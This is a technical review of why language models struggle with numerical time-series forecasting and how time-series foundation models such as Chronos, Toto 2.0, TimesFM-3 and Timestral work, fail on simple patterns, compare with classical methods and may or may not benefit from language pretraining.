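Chronos can do this because it is trained on a great many series. After similar histories, latency might be 99 in some cases, 100 in others and 101 in others. To keep its average loss low, the model has to give each of these values roughly the probability with which it occurs, so it spreads its forecast over neighbouring bins even though nothing in the loss marks them as neighbours. Minimising this loss would lead to the true distribution if data were unlimited, but with limited data the model needs many examples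 to learn which bins are close together, which a loss based on distance would build in from the start.

Researchers have several ways to make the training loss depend on how far a predicted number is from the true one. *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* describes Number Token Loss, which treats numbers as continuous values during training and works with any tokenizer. TsLLM trains with the usual loss on text and squared error on series, and Chronos-2 uses a quantile loss. Both squared error and quantile loss penalise large misses more than small ones.

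Shelim, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When can isotropy help adapt LLMs' next word prediction to numerical domains?*, point out a different weakness in the language-model objective. A model computes a raw score for each token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities, and therefore the loss, unchanged. Shelim and colleagues prove that a model can match the ideal model's probabilities exactly and still have raw scores that are useless for a later numerical task that depends on them. They argue that isotropy guards against this. A model's internal representations are isotropic if they point evenly in all directions, which makes the average similarity between different tokens' vectors close to zero.

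The evidence for isotropy is mixed. On one artificial seasonal series, cutting Chronos's input from 500 readings to 100 raised its normalised error from 0.0000066 to 0.0793 and moved the similarity slightly further from zero. But a shorter history makes forecasting harder anyway, so the drop in isotropy may be a side effect. On an artificial linear series, the similarity was about 0.25, far from isotropic, yet the error was only 0.000025. The theorem also has little bearing on forecasters that draw their values from the probabilities, as Chronos does, because the constant doesn't affect those probabilities. Although the title refers to LLMs, the five models in the study (Chronos, its successor Chronos-Bolt, Moirai, PatchTST and Lag-Llama) are all numerical forecasters, so the results show little about the effects of training on text.

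### How much numerical data the training text contains

If Chronos overcomes an unhelpful loss by training on many series, a language model trained on few should have more trouble. There seems to be no published measurement of how many long, raw numerical series the text corpora contain. Parker and colleagues write that they analyzed training corpora and found little high-quality time-series data, but they don't report the analysis. In the slides for their talk, they say that less than one part per million remained after filtering, but they don't name a corpus or explain the method.

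Training corpora might contain few numerical series because the people who assemble them want text that is worth reading, which a file of a million latency readings is not. For example, FineWeb-Edu, a well-known corpus that Parker and colleagues used to preserve TsLLM's language skills, consists of web pages selected for their educational content.

If one part per million is a share of the whole corpus, a corpus of 10 trillion tokens would contain at most 10 million tokens of numerical data. At four tokens per reading, that is 2.5 million readings, or less than ten months of the shop's latency data. Parker and colleagues pretrained TsLLM's encoder, the part that reads patches, on series containing 230 billion readings. Even if this rough estimate for the text corpus is a thousand times too low, the encoder's series would still contain about 90 times as many readings.

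Gruver and colleagues, however, got good forecasts from language models without training them on series. Text contains many short runs of numbers, in tables, financial reports and exercises, and a model can learn from these what a trend or a cycle is. It is less likely to learn from them what an error count looks like when it stays at zero for hours and then jumps, or how 40 servers' latencies move together when a database slows down. A lack of series in the training data is therefore a plausible cause of the weakness. But nobody has measured how many are missing, so the evidence comes mostly from what happens when researchers add them.

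### Attention and linear models

Some researchers suspected that the transformer architecture itself was part of the problem. In 2023, Zeng and colleagues beat several transformers at forecasting with single-layer linear models, including DLinear, which shako cites. These models multiply each past reading by a fixed weight and add up the results. Ke, Liang and colleagues note in *Curse of Attention* (2024) that some of the losing transformers had 1,000 times as many parameters as the linear models.

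Zeng and colleagues blamed attention's indifference to order. For each position in a sequence, attention scores how relevant the other positions are and adds up their contents, weighted by those scores. Unless the model is also given position information, shuffling the inputs doesn't change the result. A shuffled sentence still gives a fair idea of its subject because it contains the same words, but shuffled latency readings lose their trend and daily cycle. Other researchers thought the transformers were overfitting, or that combining several variables into one token hid the relations between them.

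Ke and colleagues proposed an explanation based on how attention learns. They showed that training a simplified network pulls some weights in a direction set by other weights. As a result, unlike a linear model, the network relies too little on the latest value when its sign is opposite to that of earlier values, even though the latest value is usually the best guide to the next one.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Transformers Fail to Forecast Time Series In-Context?*, proved a more general result. It concerns autoregressive processes, in which each value is a weighted sum of the previous p values plus random noise:

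x(t+1) = ρ₁x(t) + ρ₂x(t−1) + … + ρₚx(t−p+1) + noise

Here x is the distance from the long-run average, and the weights ρ are constant. If p = 1 and the weight is 0.9, a latency 50 milliseconds above average gives a forecast of 45 milliseconds above average for the next reading. The optimal linear predictor is the weighted sum of the last p values that has the lowest expected squared error. Linear self-attention is attention without the softmax function, which in a standard transformer turns the relevance scores into positive weights that add up to one. Theorists often leave softmax out because it makes the mathematics much harder.

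Zhou and colleagues prove that, with any finite history of n readings, the best possible single layer of linear self-attention has a larger expected squared error than the optimal linear predictor. For normally distributed noise, the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Adding layers can reduce the error, but never below that of the linear predictor.

The extra error arises because the linear predictor multiplies the last p values by fixed weights, while the attention layer multiplies them by averages computed from the input history. When the history is short, these averages are partly chance, which adds noise to the forecast. As the history gets longer, the averages stabilise, and the layer computes nearly the same weighted sum as the linear predictor. In the team's experiments on artificial data, longer histories narrowed the gap but did not close it, and adding layers improved accuracy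 only up to the linear model's level.

When data come from an autoregressive process, no model can beat the optimal linear predictor, because its only error is the noise itself. Linear self-attention's failure to beat it is therefore less damaging than it sounds. The new findings are that linear self-attention can't match that predictor either, and how large the gap is.

Zhou and colleagues also studied longer forecasts, in which a model feeds each prediction back in as input. On an autoregressive process, these forecasts drift towards the average, and their expected squared error approaches the variance of the series. This happens even with the best predictor, because past values become less informative about values further in the future, but it happens sooner with linear self-attention. When each value depends on one past value with a weight of 0.9, the best predictor's expected squared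 error reaches half the variance after about 3.3 steps, or 33 seconds for readings taken every ten seconds.

The theorem doesn't cover full transformers, which have softmax and, between their attention layers, feedforward layers. The feedforward layers process each position separately and may account for much of a transformer's forecasting ability. Zhou and colleagues mention both softmax and feedforward layers as subjects for further research and warn against concluding that transformers can't model time series. Real latency also has daily cycles, sudden changes of level and outages, which a fixed weighted sum of recent values doesn't describe well. Finally, the theorem compares two predictors that are each tuned to one known process. A pretrained forecaster has to infer from the history what kind of series it has been given, and training on other series might help with that.

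Because the attention layer in the proof receives the numbers directly, any shortfall the proof reveals comes from the architecture, not from tokens or training text. That shortfall would apply to Chronos as much as to GPT-5, so it can't explain why one forecasts better than the other.

### What a plot keeps and loses

A vision-language model can read a series from a plot instead of from number tokens. *A Picture is Worth A Thousand Numbers* (2024) examined why language models failed at reasoning about series and identified several kinds of information that are hard to get from digits. One is shape, such as the inverted or two-peaked waves that doctors look for in a heart recording. Another is time, because a bare list of readings has no timestamps and a model easily loses its place in a list of more than 1,000. When the text lists several variates one after another, readings from the same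 moment are also far apart.

A plot with labelled axes restores most of this. It shows the shape of the series and the time of each event, and simultaneous events in several variates line up vertically. Regular cycles are visible too, although a model would still need a calculation such as a Fourier transform to measure the strength of each frequency. The size of the input depends on the size of the image, so a week of latency data takes no more room than an hour of it.

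Plotting a series as an image loses precision. If a plot of one day of the shop's latency is 1,000 pixels wide and 500 high, each column of pixels has to represent eight or nine readings, or about 90 seconds. A spike in one reading may still appear as a thin vertical line, but the plot doesn't show the order of events within that time. The vertical axis loses even more precision if one stuck request pushes a reading to 30 seconds, because the axis then has to cover 30,000 milliseconds and each pixel represents 60. A faulty release that raises latency from 150 to 210 milliseconds then moves the line by a single pixel. A logarithmic axis or a closer view would reveal the change, but only if someone chooses to use one.

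Plots also become crowded as series are added. Ten lines in one image are readable, but 2,283 cover each other. Xie and colleagues report that large numbers of variates cause problems for both plots and text. Parker and colleagues add that plots limit flexibility. A model that reads series as images can't return a series in the same form, so it has to write its forecast in digits.

For many questions the lost precision hardly matters. Engineers at Datadog send one another graphs when they investigate an incident, and in Xie and colleagues' tests GPT-5 did better with plots than with the same data as text. An experiment with TsLLM suggests that an exact copy of the data isn't always the most useful input. Parker and colleagues tried an encoder that could reproduce its input almost perfectly, with about a fortieth of the standard encoder's reconstruction error. With it, the model answered 54.0%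 of questions about heart recordings correctly, compared with 55.9% with the standard encoder. They think the language model benefits more from a summary of the signal than from every detail.

### Weighing the causes

The architecture is the weakest of these explanations. Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 are both transformers, and both were well ahead of the statistical ensemble on fev-bench. Zeng and colleagues' result was a fair criticism of the transformers of its time, but it has not held up for transformers in general. The loss can't be decisive either, because the original Chronos succeeded with the same kind of loss that language models use. Chronos differs from a language model chiefly in that it uses one token per reading and learned from numerical series.

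TsLLM supports the same conclusion. Parker and colleagues built it from Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary language model, by adding an encoder for patches and training it on about 27 billion tokens of series and text. On TimeSeriesExam, a test with artificial series, its accuracy was 87.3% on the easy questions and 85.5% on the hard ones, compared with 32.9% and 25.2% for the unmodified Qwen model. On GIFT-Eval, when TsLLM saw a few examples first, its percentage error was 0.87 times that of the seasonal naive forecast, close to the 0.86 of the best specialised forecasters in the comparison. Those forecasters are older than today's leaders, but a transformer first trained on text came close to them once it had a suitable input and enough series to learn from.

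Parker and colleagues compared TsLLM with a version of Qwen that they had trained further on text alone, and the two scored almost the same on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. A model can evidently learn to read time series without losing its language abilities.

It is much harder to say whether the input format or the training data matters more. TsLLM changed both, along with the loss, and over half of its training tokens came from artificial examples, which may have resembled the artificial exam. TempoWave is better evidence that the format matters, because it was compared with other language models that forecast from tokenised numbers. The probing studies suggest the format matters less, since they show that models can recover values from ordinary tokens quite accurately. To separate the two, researchers could train two copies of one language model on the same series, one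 using digits and the other using patches, with equal compute.

Even if more training data eliminated every misreading, the format would still matter in monitoring because of the volume of data. A company with a million metrics, each recorded every ten seconds, collects 8.64 billion readings a day. Those readings take up at least 35 billion tokens as text, compared with 270 million patches.

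## How time-series foundation models work and where they fail

The leading time-series foundation models of 2026 make forecasts from past readings in much the same way. Toto 2.0 is a convenient example because Khwaja and colleagues describe each step in detail. Suppose it has to forecast the next hour of the shop's latency, or 360 readings, from the readings so far.

### From readings to a forecast

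Monitoring data vary widely in scale. Some latencies are a few microseconds and others several seconds, while request rates can run into the millions. Toto 2.0 therefore first scales each series by subtracting a typical level from every reading and dividing the result by a typical spread. It computes both from the readings up to that point, because using later readings would leak information about the future during training. If the level is 150 milliseconds and the spread is 20, a reading of 152 becomes 0.1 and a reading of 210 becomes 3.

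A stuck request can still produce an enormous number. To deal with this, Toto 2.0 applies the inverse hyperbolic sine to the scaled values:

arcsinh(z) = log(z + √(z² + 1))

Here log is the natural logarithm. Small values hardly change, so 0.1 stays at about 0.1. Large values shrink to roughly log(2z), so 10,000 becomes about 9.9. Unlike an ordinary logarithm, the function accepts zero and negative numbers. With the shop's figures, a 30-second reading becomes about 8.0 and the faulty release's 210 milliseconds becomes about 1.8, both still easy to distinguish from normal latency.

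The model then cuts the series into patches of 32 readings, each covering a little over five minutes, and a small network turns each patch into a vector. Toto 2.0 trains on histories of 4,096 readings, or 128 patches. At one reading every ten seconds, that is about 11 hours, too short to cover a full daily cycle. An engineer who wants the forecast to reflect yesterday's afternoon peak would probably have to average the readings first. With one-minute averages, 4,096 readings cover almost three days.

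The vectors pass through a transformer with two kinds of attention layer. One kind updates each patch's vector using earlier patches of the same series. The other uses patches of other series from the same period, so the vector for latency at 2 pm can include information about the database's load then.

Older models forecast one patch at a time and fed each forecast back in as input. The first version of Toto needed up to 16 passes to forecast 1,024 readings, and an error in an early patch could spread to all the later ones. Toto 2.0 uses contiguous patch masking, a technique from an earlier forecasting model called TiRex. During training, the network learns to fill in hidden runs of up to 16 patches. To forecast the next hour, it adds 12 hidden patches to the end of the history and fills them in with a single pass. On artificial signals, single-pass forecasts generally stayed coherent for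 about 768 readings, or just over two hours of the shop's latency. For longer horizons, the model can work in blocks, treating the median forecast for each block as measured data.

For every future reading, the model returns nine quantiles, from the 10th to the 90th percentile. Latency should stay below the 90th percentile 90% of the time. The pinball loss trains the model to find these values. If y is the actual value, q the prediction and τ the quantile level, then

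loss = τ(y − q) when y is at least q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) when y is below q.

For the 0.9 quantile and an actual latency of 120 milliseconds, a prediction of 100 has a pinball loss of 0.9 × 20 = 18, while a prediction of 140 has a loss of 0.1 × 20 = 2. Because guessing low is penalized nine times as heavily as guessing high, training raises the prediction until only one outcome in ten lies above it. At that point, raising it by another millisecond would reduce the loss by 0.9 on one outcome in ten and increase it by 0.1 on each of the other nine, so the total would not change. For the median, the loss is half the absolute error. Twice the average pinball loss over all quantile levels from 0 to 1 equals the CRPS, so these models train on something very close to the score that benchmarks use.

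Nine quantiles provide only coarse alarm thresholds. Even if the 90th percentile were perfectly accurate, 864 of the day's 8,640 latency readings would exceed it. An engineer who wants one alarm a week needs either a much higher threshold than the model supplies or a rule for how long latency must stay high before the alarm goes off.

### Artificial training series

Computer programs generate much of these models' training data. A program might choose a random slope, add cycles of 20 and 500 steps, and insert a jump and some noise. Each run produces a series with different components. A network trained to forecast millions of these series learns to infer from past values which components are present and how they will continue. Toto 2.0 uses the generator from *TempoPFN* (2025), a forecasting model pretrained only on artificial series. The generator produces many series with drifting trends,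 abrupt changes and long-range dependencies.

Artificial data help partly because public collections contain few examples of some important patterns, such as sudden changes of level. Developers can make these patterns as common as they like in generated data. They can also create clearly related series, which are hard to find in large numbers. Chronos-2's developers did this by imposing dependencies on series from separate generators. Artificial series also can't contain copies of benchmark data, which makes a good zero-shot score more convincing.

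Khwaja and colleagues used an automatic search to choose the training mix for a small version of Toto 2.0. The best mix it found was more than half artificial data and contained no public data. *Timestral* (2026), the technical report on Mistral's models, describes pretraining on artificial series alone, then training further on a mix of real and artificial series. Relying on artificial data is risky because developers have to think of a pattern before they can generate it, and a model may handle patterns outside the generator's range badly.

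### TimesFM-3 and Timestral

Google's TimesFM-3 and Mistral's Timestral broadly follow this outline. They differ mainly in their training data and in how they learn to forecast several patches at once.

| | TimesFM-3 | Timestral |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 31 August 2026 | 15 October 2026 |
| Parameters | 330 million | 5, 28, 123 or 209 million |
| Pretraining data | Real and artificial series | Artificial series only |
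| Learning to forecast | Hides patches and fills them in | Keeps the history and adds separate forecast tokens |

TimesFM-3 reads patches of 32 values and writes its forecast in patches of 64. Google Research's *TimesFM 3.0 (PyTorch)*, the model's download page, lists its real-world training data as Wikipedia page views, Google search trends and a public collection of time series. The page also lists a non-commercial licence, so the shop couldn't just download the weights and use them to monitor its servers.

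Timestral's developers considered contiguous patch masking a waste of data. If training hides the readings from 2 pm to 3 pm, they look like missing values, and the model can't use them to forecast 4 pm. Mistral's alternative, decoupled horizon forecasting, keeps the full history in place and has separate forecast tokens read from it. The tokens for 2 pm to 3 pm use only readings from before 2 pm, while those for 4 pm can also use the readings in between. Each reading can therefore serve as a target for one forecast and as history for another.

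Both models accept information about the future, such as a calendar of planned sales. Jain and Sen explain that in TimesFM-3, each token for such a calendar combines the current patch with upcoming ones. Timestral also accepts categories such as "running" and "under maintenance" directly. Writing these as 1 and 2 would suggest an order they don't have.

When Timestral came out, it led GIFT-Eval, TIME and fev-bench, and its second-largest version came second on every metric the team reported. Toto 2.0 had led the foundation models on GIFT-Eval and TIME in June. Timestral's 28-million-parameter version also beat Chronos-2, which is about four times larger, on those two benchmarks. The 123-million-parameter version scored within 0.2% of the largest Timestral model, so extra size made little difference at the top of the family.

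### How much the architecture matters

A ranking can't show how much the new forecast tokens contributed, because Timestral and TimesFM-3 were also trained on different data. Wen, Gifford and colleagues argue in *Beyond the leaderboard* that this problem affects the whole field. Each team changes the data, training method and architecture together, and the architecture tends to get the credit.

Wen and colleagues at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and IBM built a deliberately ordinary model, PatchTST-FM, to test this. It is a standard transformer with unmodified attention, trained only on public data. It matched or narrowly beat leading specialised designs on the GIFT-Eval and TIME benchmarks, including TimesFM-2.5 and TiRex on GIFT-Eval. The team attributes the model's performance to its training data, its masking method and the length of history it can use.

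Khwaja and colleagues found similar results in their June 2026 comparison. On GIFT-Eval, PatchTST-FM had an average rank of 23.1 for probabilistic forecasts, just ahead of Chronos-2 at 23.5. On TIME, it was behind Chronos-2, at 5.04 to 4.03.

Time-series foundation models may not even need to be transformers. TiRex has only 35 million parameters and is a recurrent network, which reads a series in order and keeps a running summary of it. *Foundation or Formula* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) tested several models on 1,000 monthly series from M4, a 2018 forecasting competition. TiRex did slightly better than Chronos-2 and TimesFM-3.

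These results make it unlikely that a special kind of attention explains why one leading model beats another. The patches, scaling and quantile outputs that PatchTST-FM shares with the other models may still matter a great deal, since nobody tested PatchTST-FM without them.

### Simple patterns that defeat the models

An average over a hundred tasks can hide failures on easy ones. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such failures with SimpleTimeBench, a set of tests that generates series from 28 processes, including straight lines, regular waves and pure noise. Each series has 208 values of history and 48 to forecast, and the ideal forecast is known. For a straight line, for example, it is the rest of the line, and for noise it is the average with a constant margin of uncertainty.

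The team tested Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto, all older than TimesFM-3 and Timestral. Chronos-2 was the most reliable. The table shows Chronos-2's error on some of the series as a multiple of the error from always forecasting the historical average.

| Series | Chronos-2's relative error |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.01 |
| Sawtooth wave | 0.03 |
| Wave that dies away | 0.13 |
| Exponential growth | 0.24 |
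| Wave with changing frequency | 1.06 |

Chronos-2 forecast straight lines and regular cycles almost perfectly, but on a wave whose frequency changes it did worse than predicting the historical average. On exponential growth it easily beat that very weak baseline but still fell well short of the exact answer. The real series moved 1.9 times as much from one step to the next as the forecast did. This kind of growth occurs in computer systems. Programs often resend failed requests, for example, and the extra load makes more requests fail. A forecast that underestimates the growth would give engineers less time to react.

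Ghoroghchian and colleagues trace several failures to a bias towards the historical average. On trends and waves, Chronos-2's forecast lay between the average and the actual value 69% of the time, Toto's 66% and Moirai's 80%. An unbiased model would score 50%. The measure counts only the direction of the misses, so Chronos-2 scored 98% on straight lines even though its error there was close to zero.

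Additional series caused more serious problems. In one version of the tests, the model also received a second, unrelated series of the same kind, which it should have ignored. On random walks, where each value is the previous one plus a random step, this raised Moirai's error from 1.07 times to 4.75 times the error of a forecast that repeats the last value. Toto's forecasts worsened about as much, while Chronos-2's stayed the same.

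In another version, the second series is a copy of the first that runs 48 steps ahead, so its history already contains every value to be forecast. A model only has to detect the delay and copy the values. Chronos-2's error on random walks fell only slightly, from 1.02 to 0.98 times the error of repeating the last value. It forecast them almost perfectly when it received the copy without a delay, as a series whose future values were known. The network can therefore copy from another series, but it failed to detect that one series was ahead of the other.

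An engineer would want a model to notice such delays, because the number of requests waiting for the shop's database might rise several minutes before latency does. Ghoroghchian and colleagues tested whether the weakness affects real data, using water flow at two points about 100 miles apart on the Delaware River. Changes upstream reach the lower point after roughly 14 hours. The researchers compared Chronos-2 with an 840-parameter version of DLinear trained for a few minutes on the river's own data. Adding the upstream readings cut DLinear's MASE from 8.82 to 6.69 and Chronos-2's from 7.16 to 6.74.

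DLinear made better use of the upstream data, but the final scores were nearly the same, and Chronos-2 still had the lower percentage error. The difference in how well they used the data was much larger in an artificial test that gave the models Nvidia's share price 16 days early. DLinear's MASE fell from 11.29 to 4.29, while Chronos-2's fell only from 10.56 to 9.90.

Berthelier, Baranova and colleagues, in *Investigating simple target-covariate relationships for Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS*, also found that Chronos-2 was poor at picking up simple relationships between series. TabPFN-TS, a forecaster based on a model for tables of data, did better, especially over short horizons, so not all pretrained models share this weakness. TimesFM-3 may also be less affected. Jain and Sen report that its average rank improved on all three benchmarks when it received related series, although benchmarks rarely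 contain an indicator as clear as the upstream gauge.

### What fine-tuning repaired and damaged

Ghoroghchian and colleagues fine-tuned Chronos-2, meaning they trained the finished model further on selected data, to find out whether its failures came from its design or its training. When they used only exponential series, several measures of its performance on such series improved by more than 50%, so scaling doesn't make exponential growth impossible to learn. When they also included constant series, straight lines and staircases, Chronos-2 stayed good at those, and its pull towards the average on exponential series weakened by 26%.

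The team also trained the model on noise and other unpredictable series, each paired with a copy that showed the same values earlier. On random walks, the model's error fell from 1.02 to 0.77 times the error from repeating the last value. This is real progress, but a perfect model would have scored zero, because the copy contains every value the model had to predict.

The same training made Chronos-2 less accurate on some kinds of data. On Cauchy noise, which contains extreme outliers, its error relative to the historical average rose from 0.86 to 0.98, and on series with isolated spikes its error rose by about 3%. Its percentage error multiplied on several other kinds of noise, but that measure is unreliable when values are close to zero.

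Finally, the team trained Chronos-2 on all 28 processes together. Its errors relative to the simple baselines fell by only 1–2%, it still made little use of the copies, and it got better at some patterns at the expense of others. Ghoroghchian and colleagues suspect that the architecture can't hold all these abilities at once. The evidence for this is thin, because they tried only one model with one set of training options, and they accept that longer training or a different method might help. Their experiment with the copies also showed that the network can learn to use a leading series, and they think the network would have improved further with more training.

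### Where classical methods still win

Khwaja and colleagues concede that classical statistical methods have advantages over foundation models, including their own. Classical methods continue simple signals cleanly and behave predictably on data unlike anything in a training set. When the statistical model is right, they also widen their forecast ranges correctly as the horizon gets longer. For a random walk, the range should grow with the square root of the number of steps, so it should be ten times as wide after 100 steps as after one. The largest version of Toto 2.0 lost some of the structure of a signal made of three regular cycles when forecasting 8,192 steps. A properly fitted seasonal model would have continued that signal without difficulty.

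Ebrahim and colleagues compared TimesFM-3 with classical methods on 7,200 artificial series from nine processes, mostly over 12 steps. TimesFM-3 was the safer choice because its error was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method for a given process and length. For automatic ARIMA, the most reliable classical method, that ratio reached 2.22. TimesFM-3 also handled a sudden change of level well, such as the one caused by the shop's faulty release. Its 80% ranges contained 83–89% of the outcomes. The classical ranges were about twice as wide and so contained at least 97%.

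Much of this advantage came from short histories. Automatic ARIMA did worst when the history contained only two seasonal cycles, too few for it to fit a seasonal model. With four or more cycles, its error was 21–24% lower than TimesFM-3's on one strongly seasonal process. Even the seasonal naive forecast beat TimesFM-3 on that process at every history length. Unlike TimesFM-3, the classical methods were given the cycle length, but adding the month of the year to TimesFM-3's input usually made its forecasts slightly worse.

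At longer horizons, for a series that had grown and then levelled off near 200, TimesFM-3 forecast a fall to 128 within 48 steps and Chronos-2 a fall to 146, although nothing in the series was declining. Ebrahim and colleagues couldn't determine why. A similar error for a disk that had filled to a steady 90% would wrongly suggest that space was about to become available.

TimesFM-3 had no advantage on series that are mostly zero, as many error counts are. On a process that was zero about 70% of the time, its median forecast had a worse MASE than always forecasting zero. Its quantiles were also slightly less accurate than the quantiles of the past values, which can be computed without a model. But the zeros and non-zero values in this process came at random, so the history had no further pattern to learn. Real errors often come in bursts, which a model might be able to use.

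TimesFM-3 had an average MASE (lower is better) of 0.607 on 101 economic series, compared with 0.540 for automatic ARIMA, but the difference was not statistically significant. The outcomes were from January 2025 to June 2026, later than the model's documented training data.

Skill at forecasting has also helped little with anomaly detection so far. *When Foundation Models Are One-Liners* tested five families of foundation models, including Chronos and TimesFM, as detectors that raise an alarm when readings differ too much from what the model forecast or reconstructed. None did significantly better than two formulas, each one line of code long. The first measures how much the most recent readings vary, and the second squares the change from one reading to the next.

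## Does language pretraining improve numerical forecasts?

LLMTime has a language model continue a series as text, while Chronos uses a language model's architecture but is trained only on numbers. A third approach builds a numerical forecaster around a language model already trained on text. The forecaster takes in patches of readings and outputs forecast values, and the language model never reads or writes the readings as digits. If training on text teaches a network something general about sequences, this design should benefit from it without the drawbacks of representing numbers as tokens.

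### A language model inside a forecaster

*Time-LLM* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known forecaster of this kind. The model handles each variate separately. Like Toto 2.0, it scales the readings, cuts them into patches and turns each patch into a vector.

The language model inside Time-LLM has learned to process word vectors, so the next step converts the patches into combinations of them. Time-LLM condenses the language model's vocabulary into a much smaller set of "text prototypes", each a weighted mixture of word vectors. Attention then compares each patch with the prototypes and replaces it with a blend of those that fit best. Jin and colleagues illustrate this with prototypes for phrases such as "short up" and "steady down". A patch in which the shop's latency jumps and then slowly recovers would become a blend of the two. Training adjusts the prototypes only to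 reduce the forecast error, so they don't need to have such readable meanings for the method to work.

Time-LLM places a plain-language prompt before the patches. The prompt describes the dataset and the task and lists statistics about the input, including its minimum, maximum, median and the direction of its trend. The prompt and the patches then pass through Llama-7B, a language model from Meta whose weights stay fixed. A final trained layer turns the outputs for the patches into a forecast.

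Jin and colleagues hoped that the language model would contribute pattern recognition, reasoning and the ability to learn from few examples. In their tests, Time-LLM beat the specialised forecasters of the time, especially when training data were scarce. But these tests don't show which part of Time-LLM was responsible. PatchTST-FM later showed that scaling, patches and a trained output layer can make a good forecaster without a language model.

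### Taking the language model out

To find out what the language model contributes, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, removed it. They studied Time-LLM and two forecasters built around GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. One of these, OneFitsAll, trains only GPT-2's position vectors and normalisation layers. The other, CALF, adds small trainable matrices to GPT-2. After reproducing the published results with the original code and settings, the team built three simpler versions of each forecaster:

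- one with no language model, in which the patch vectors go straight to the final layer
- one with a single attention layer in the language model's place
- one with a single transformer block, which is an attention layer followed by a feedforward layer.

The team initialized the replacement layers with random weights and trained them together with the rest of each forecaster, whose design was unchanged.

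The 13 datasets included weather, road traffic, electricity use, flu cases, exchange rates and taxi rides. Two error measures per dataset gave 26 comparisons for each forecaster. At least one simpler version beat Time-LLM in all 26, CALF in 22 and OneFitsAll in 19.

These counts favour the simpler versions, because the original Time-LLM had to have a lower error than all three at once. Comparing it with one version at a time shows a smaller gap. In the published figures, the version with no language model had the lower error in 16 of the 26 comparisons and the full Time-LLM in nine, with one tie. The version with a transformer block had a lower error than the full Time-LLM in 19 comparisons and a higher one in five, with two ties. Many of the differences were small, so the language model seems to have made little difference to accuracy, although it greatly increased the computation needed.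 The table shows the size of each forecaster and its training time on the weather data.

| Forecaster | Parameters | Training time | Parameters without the language model | Training time without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-LLM | 6,642 million | 3,003 minutes | 0.2 million | 1.9 minutes |
| OneFitsAll | 86 million | 152 minutes | 4 million | 16 minutes |
| CALF | 180 million | 12 minutes | 8 million | 2.3 minutes |

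To test whether language pretraining helped CALF, Tan and colleagues replaced its GPT-2 weights with random ones and trained the network from scratch. Across 16 comparisons of four training arrangements, training from scratch came first eight times, and the original method of fine-tuning the language weights came first three times. They also trained models on only a tenth of the data, the setting where Jin and colleagues had seen the greatest advantage. In that test, Time-LLM and its version with no language model performed about equally, and CALF was worse than at least one simpler version in 12 of 14 cases.

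Another test scrambled the order of the input readings. If the language model helps the forecaster use that order, scrambling should hurt the full forecaster more than the simpler versions. On hourly data from power equipment, scrambling raised Time-LLM's error by 52% and the simpler versions' errors by 50–56%. On the flu data, it raised Time-LLM's error more, by 99% compared with 73–77%, but that dataset has only 966 weekly readings.

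In their survey of forecasting agents, Xu and colleagues call the evidence on language models in forecasters mixed. They say that an experiment that removes the language model should keep the encoder, the normalisation and the amount of tuning the same, because otherwise it tests a different system and doesn't measure what language pretraining contributes. They offer this as a general rule and don't accuse Tan and colleagues of breaking it. The 2024 study followed it fairly closely, since it kept the surrounding layers and the original settings. Those settings had been chosen for the versions with a language model, which if anything put the simpler versions at a disadvantage.

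Taking Llama-7B out of a forecaster removes both a very large network and what that network learned from text, and either could affect the forecasts. Tan and colleagues separated the two only for CALF, which they also tested with random weights. They trained each forecaster on one dataset at a time, which may be too little data for a large network to be useful.

### More data and different starting weights

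Qiu, Tong and colleagues repeated the experiment on a much larger scale in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting* (2026). They trained forecasters built around GPT-2 on 55 datasets together and kept seven others for testing, with more than eight billion readings in all. They compared versions that had GPT-2 with its language weights, GPT-2 with random weights, and no GPT-2.

One design keeps GPT-2's weights fixed, as Time-LLM does with Llama's. Language weights beat random weights on all 17 test datasets, but this was almost inevitable because a network with fixed random weights can't learn and mostly scrambles its input. On every dataset, forecasts were worse with it than without it. The second design is a better test because it trains GPT-2 along with the other layers. Starting from language weights then beat starting from random ones on seven of the ten datasets represented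 in training and on five of the seven that weren't. It reduced the mean absolute error by about 4% on the first group and 2% on the second, based on geometric means of the published errors.

The benefit was greatest for series whose typical values shift over time, such as exchange rates. On steadier series, such as road traffic and electricity use, the forecaster with fixed weights did better without GPT-2. Qiu and colleagues also trained a small router that sends each patch either through GPT-2 or around it. The router sent 14–21% of patches through GPT-2 on the four steadiest datasets and 59–73% on the other familiar ones. The shop's latency, which changes level with new releases, might belong with the second group.

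Replacing GPT-2 with the much stronger Qwen3 didn't reliably improve the forecasts. Removing the text prompt, which named the dataset and gave some background, made them worse, especially on unfamiliar data, so part of the benefit may come from context rather than skill at continuing curves. This is uncertain because Xu and colleagues describe systems in which meaningless filler text improves forecasts as much as real information does.

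The most direct way to isolate the effect of language pretraining is to train one network twice on the same series, starting once from language weights and once from random ones. Ansari and colleagues saw no improvement from language weights when they tried this with Chronos. *Random Initialization Can't Catch Up* (Riachi, Rasul and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result for T5, the family of language models Chronos is based on. Networks that started from language weights had lower error on held-out series and kept improving after the randomly initialized ones had stopped. The paper concludes that no amount of extra numerical data would have closed the gap. Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained further to follow instructions, did worse than plain T5 throughout. This is consistent with what Gruver and colleagues suspected, that turning a language model into an assistant harms its forecasts.

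The networks with random starting weights got worse as they got larger, which casts some doubt on this comparison because the training settings may not have suited them. Riachi and colleagues also say they can't yet tell whether text and time series share some structure or whether the language models had more training in total.

Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* that language and time series share structure. When they trained a small Qwen3 model to forecast, it needed 6.8 times as many training steps to reach the same accuracy if it started from random weights instead of language-pretrained ones. To explain this, they ran 1,920 Wikipedia extracts through the pretrained model before it had seen any time series. They looked for a single weighted sum of the model's internal state that would trace a realistic curve as the model read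 each extract. The closest matches to the resulting curves were 686 different real series, compared with 54 when the model had random weights.

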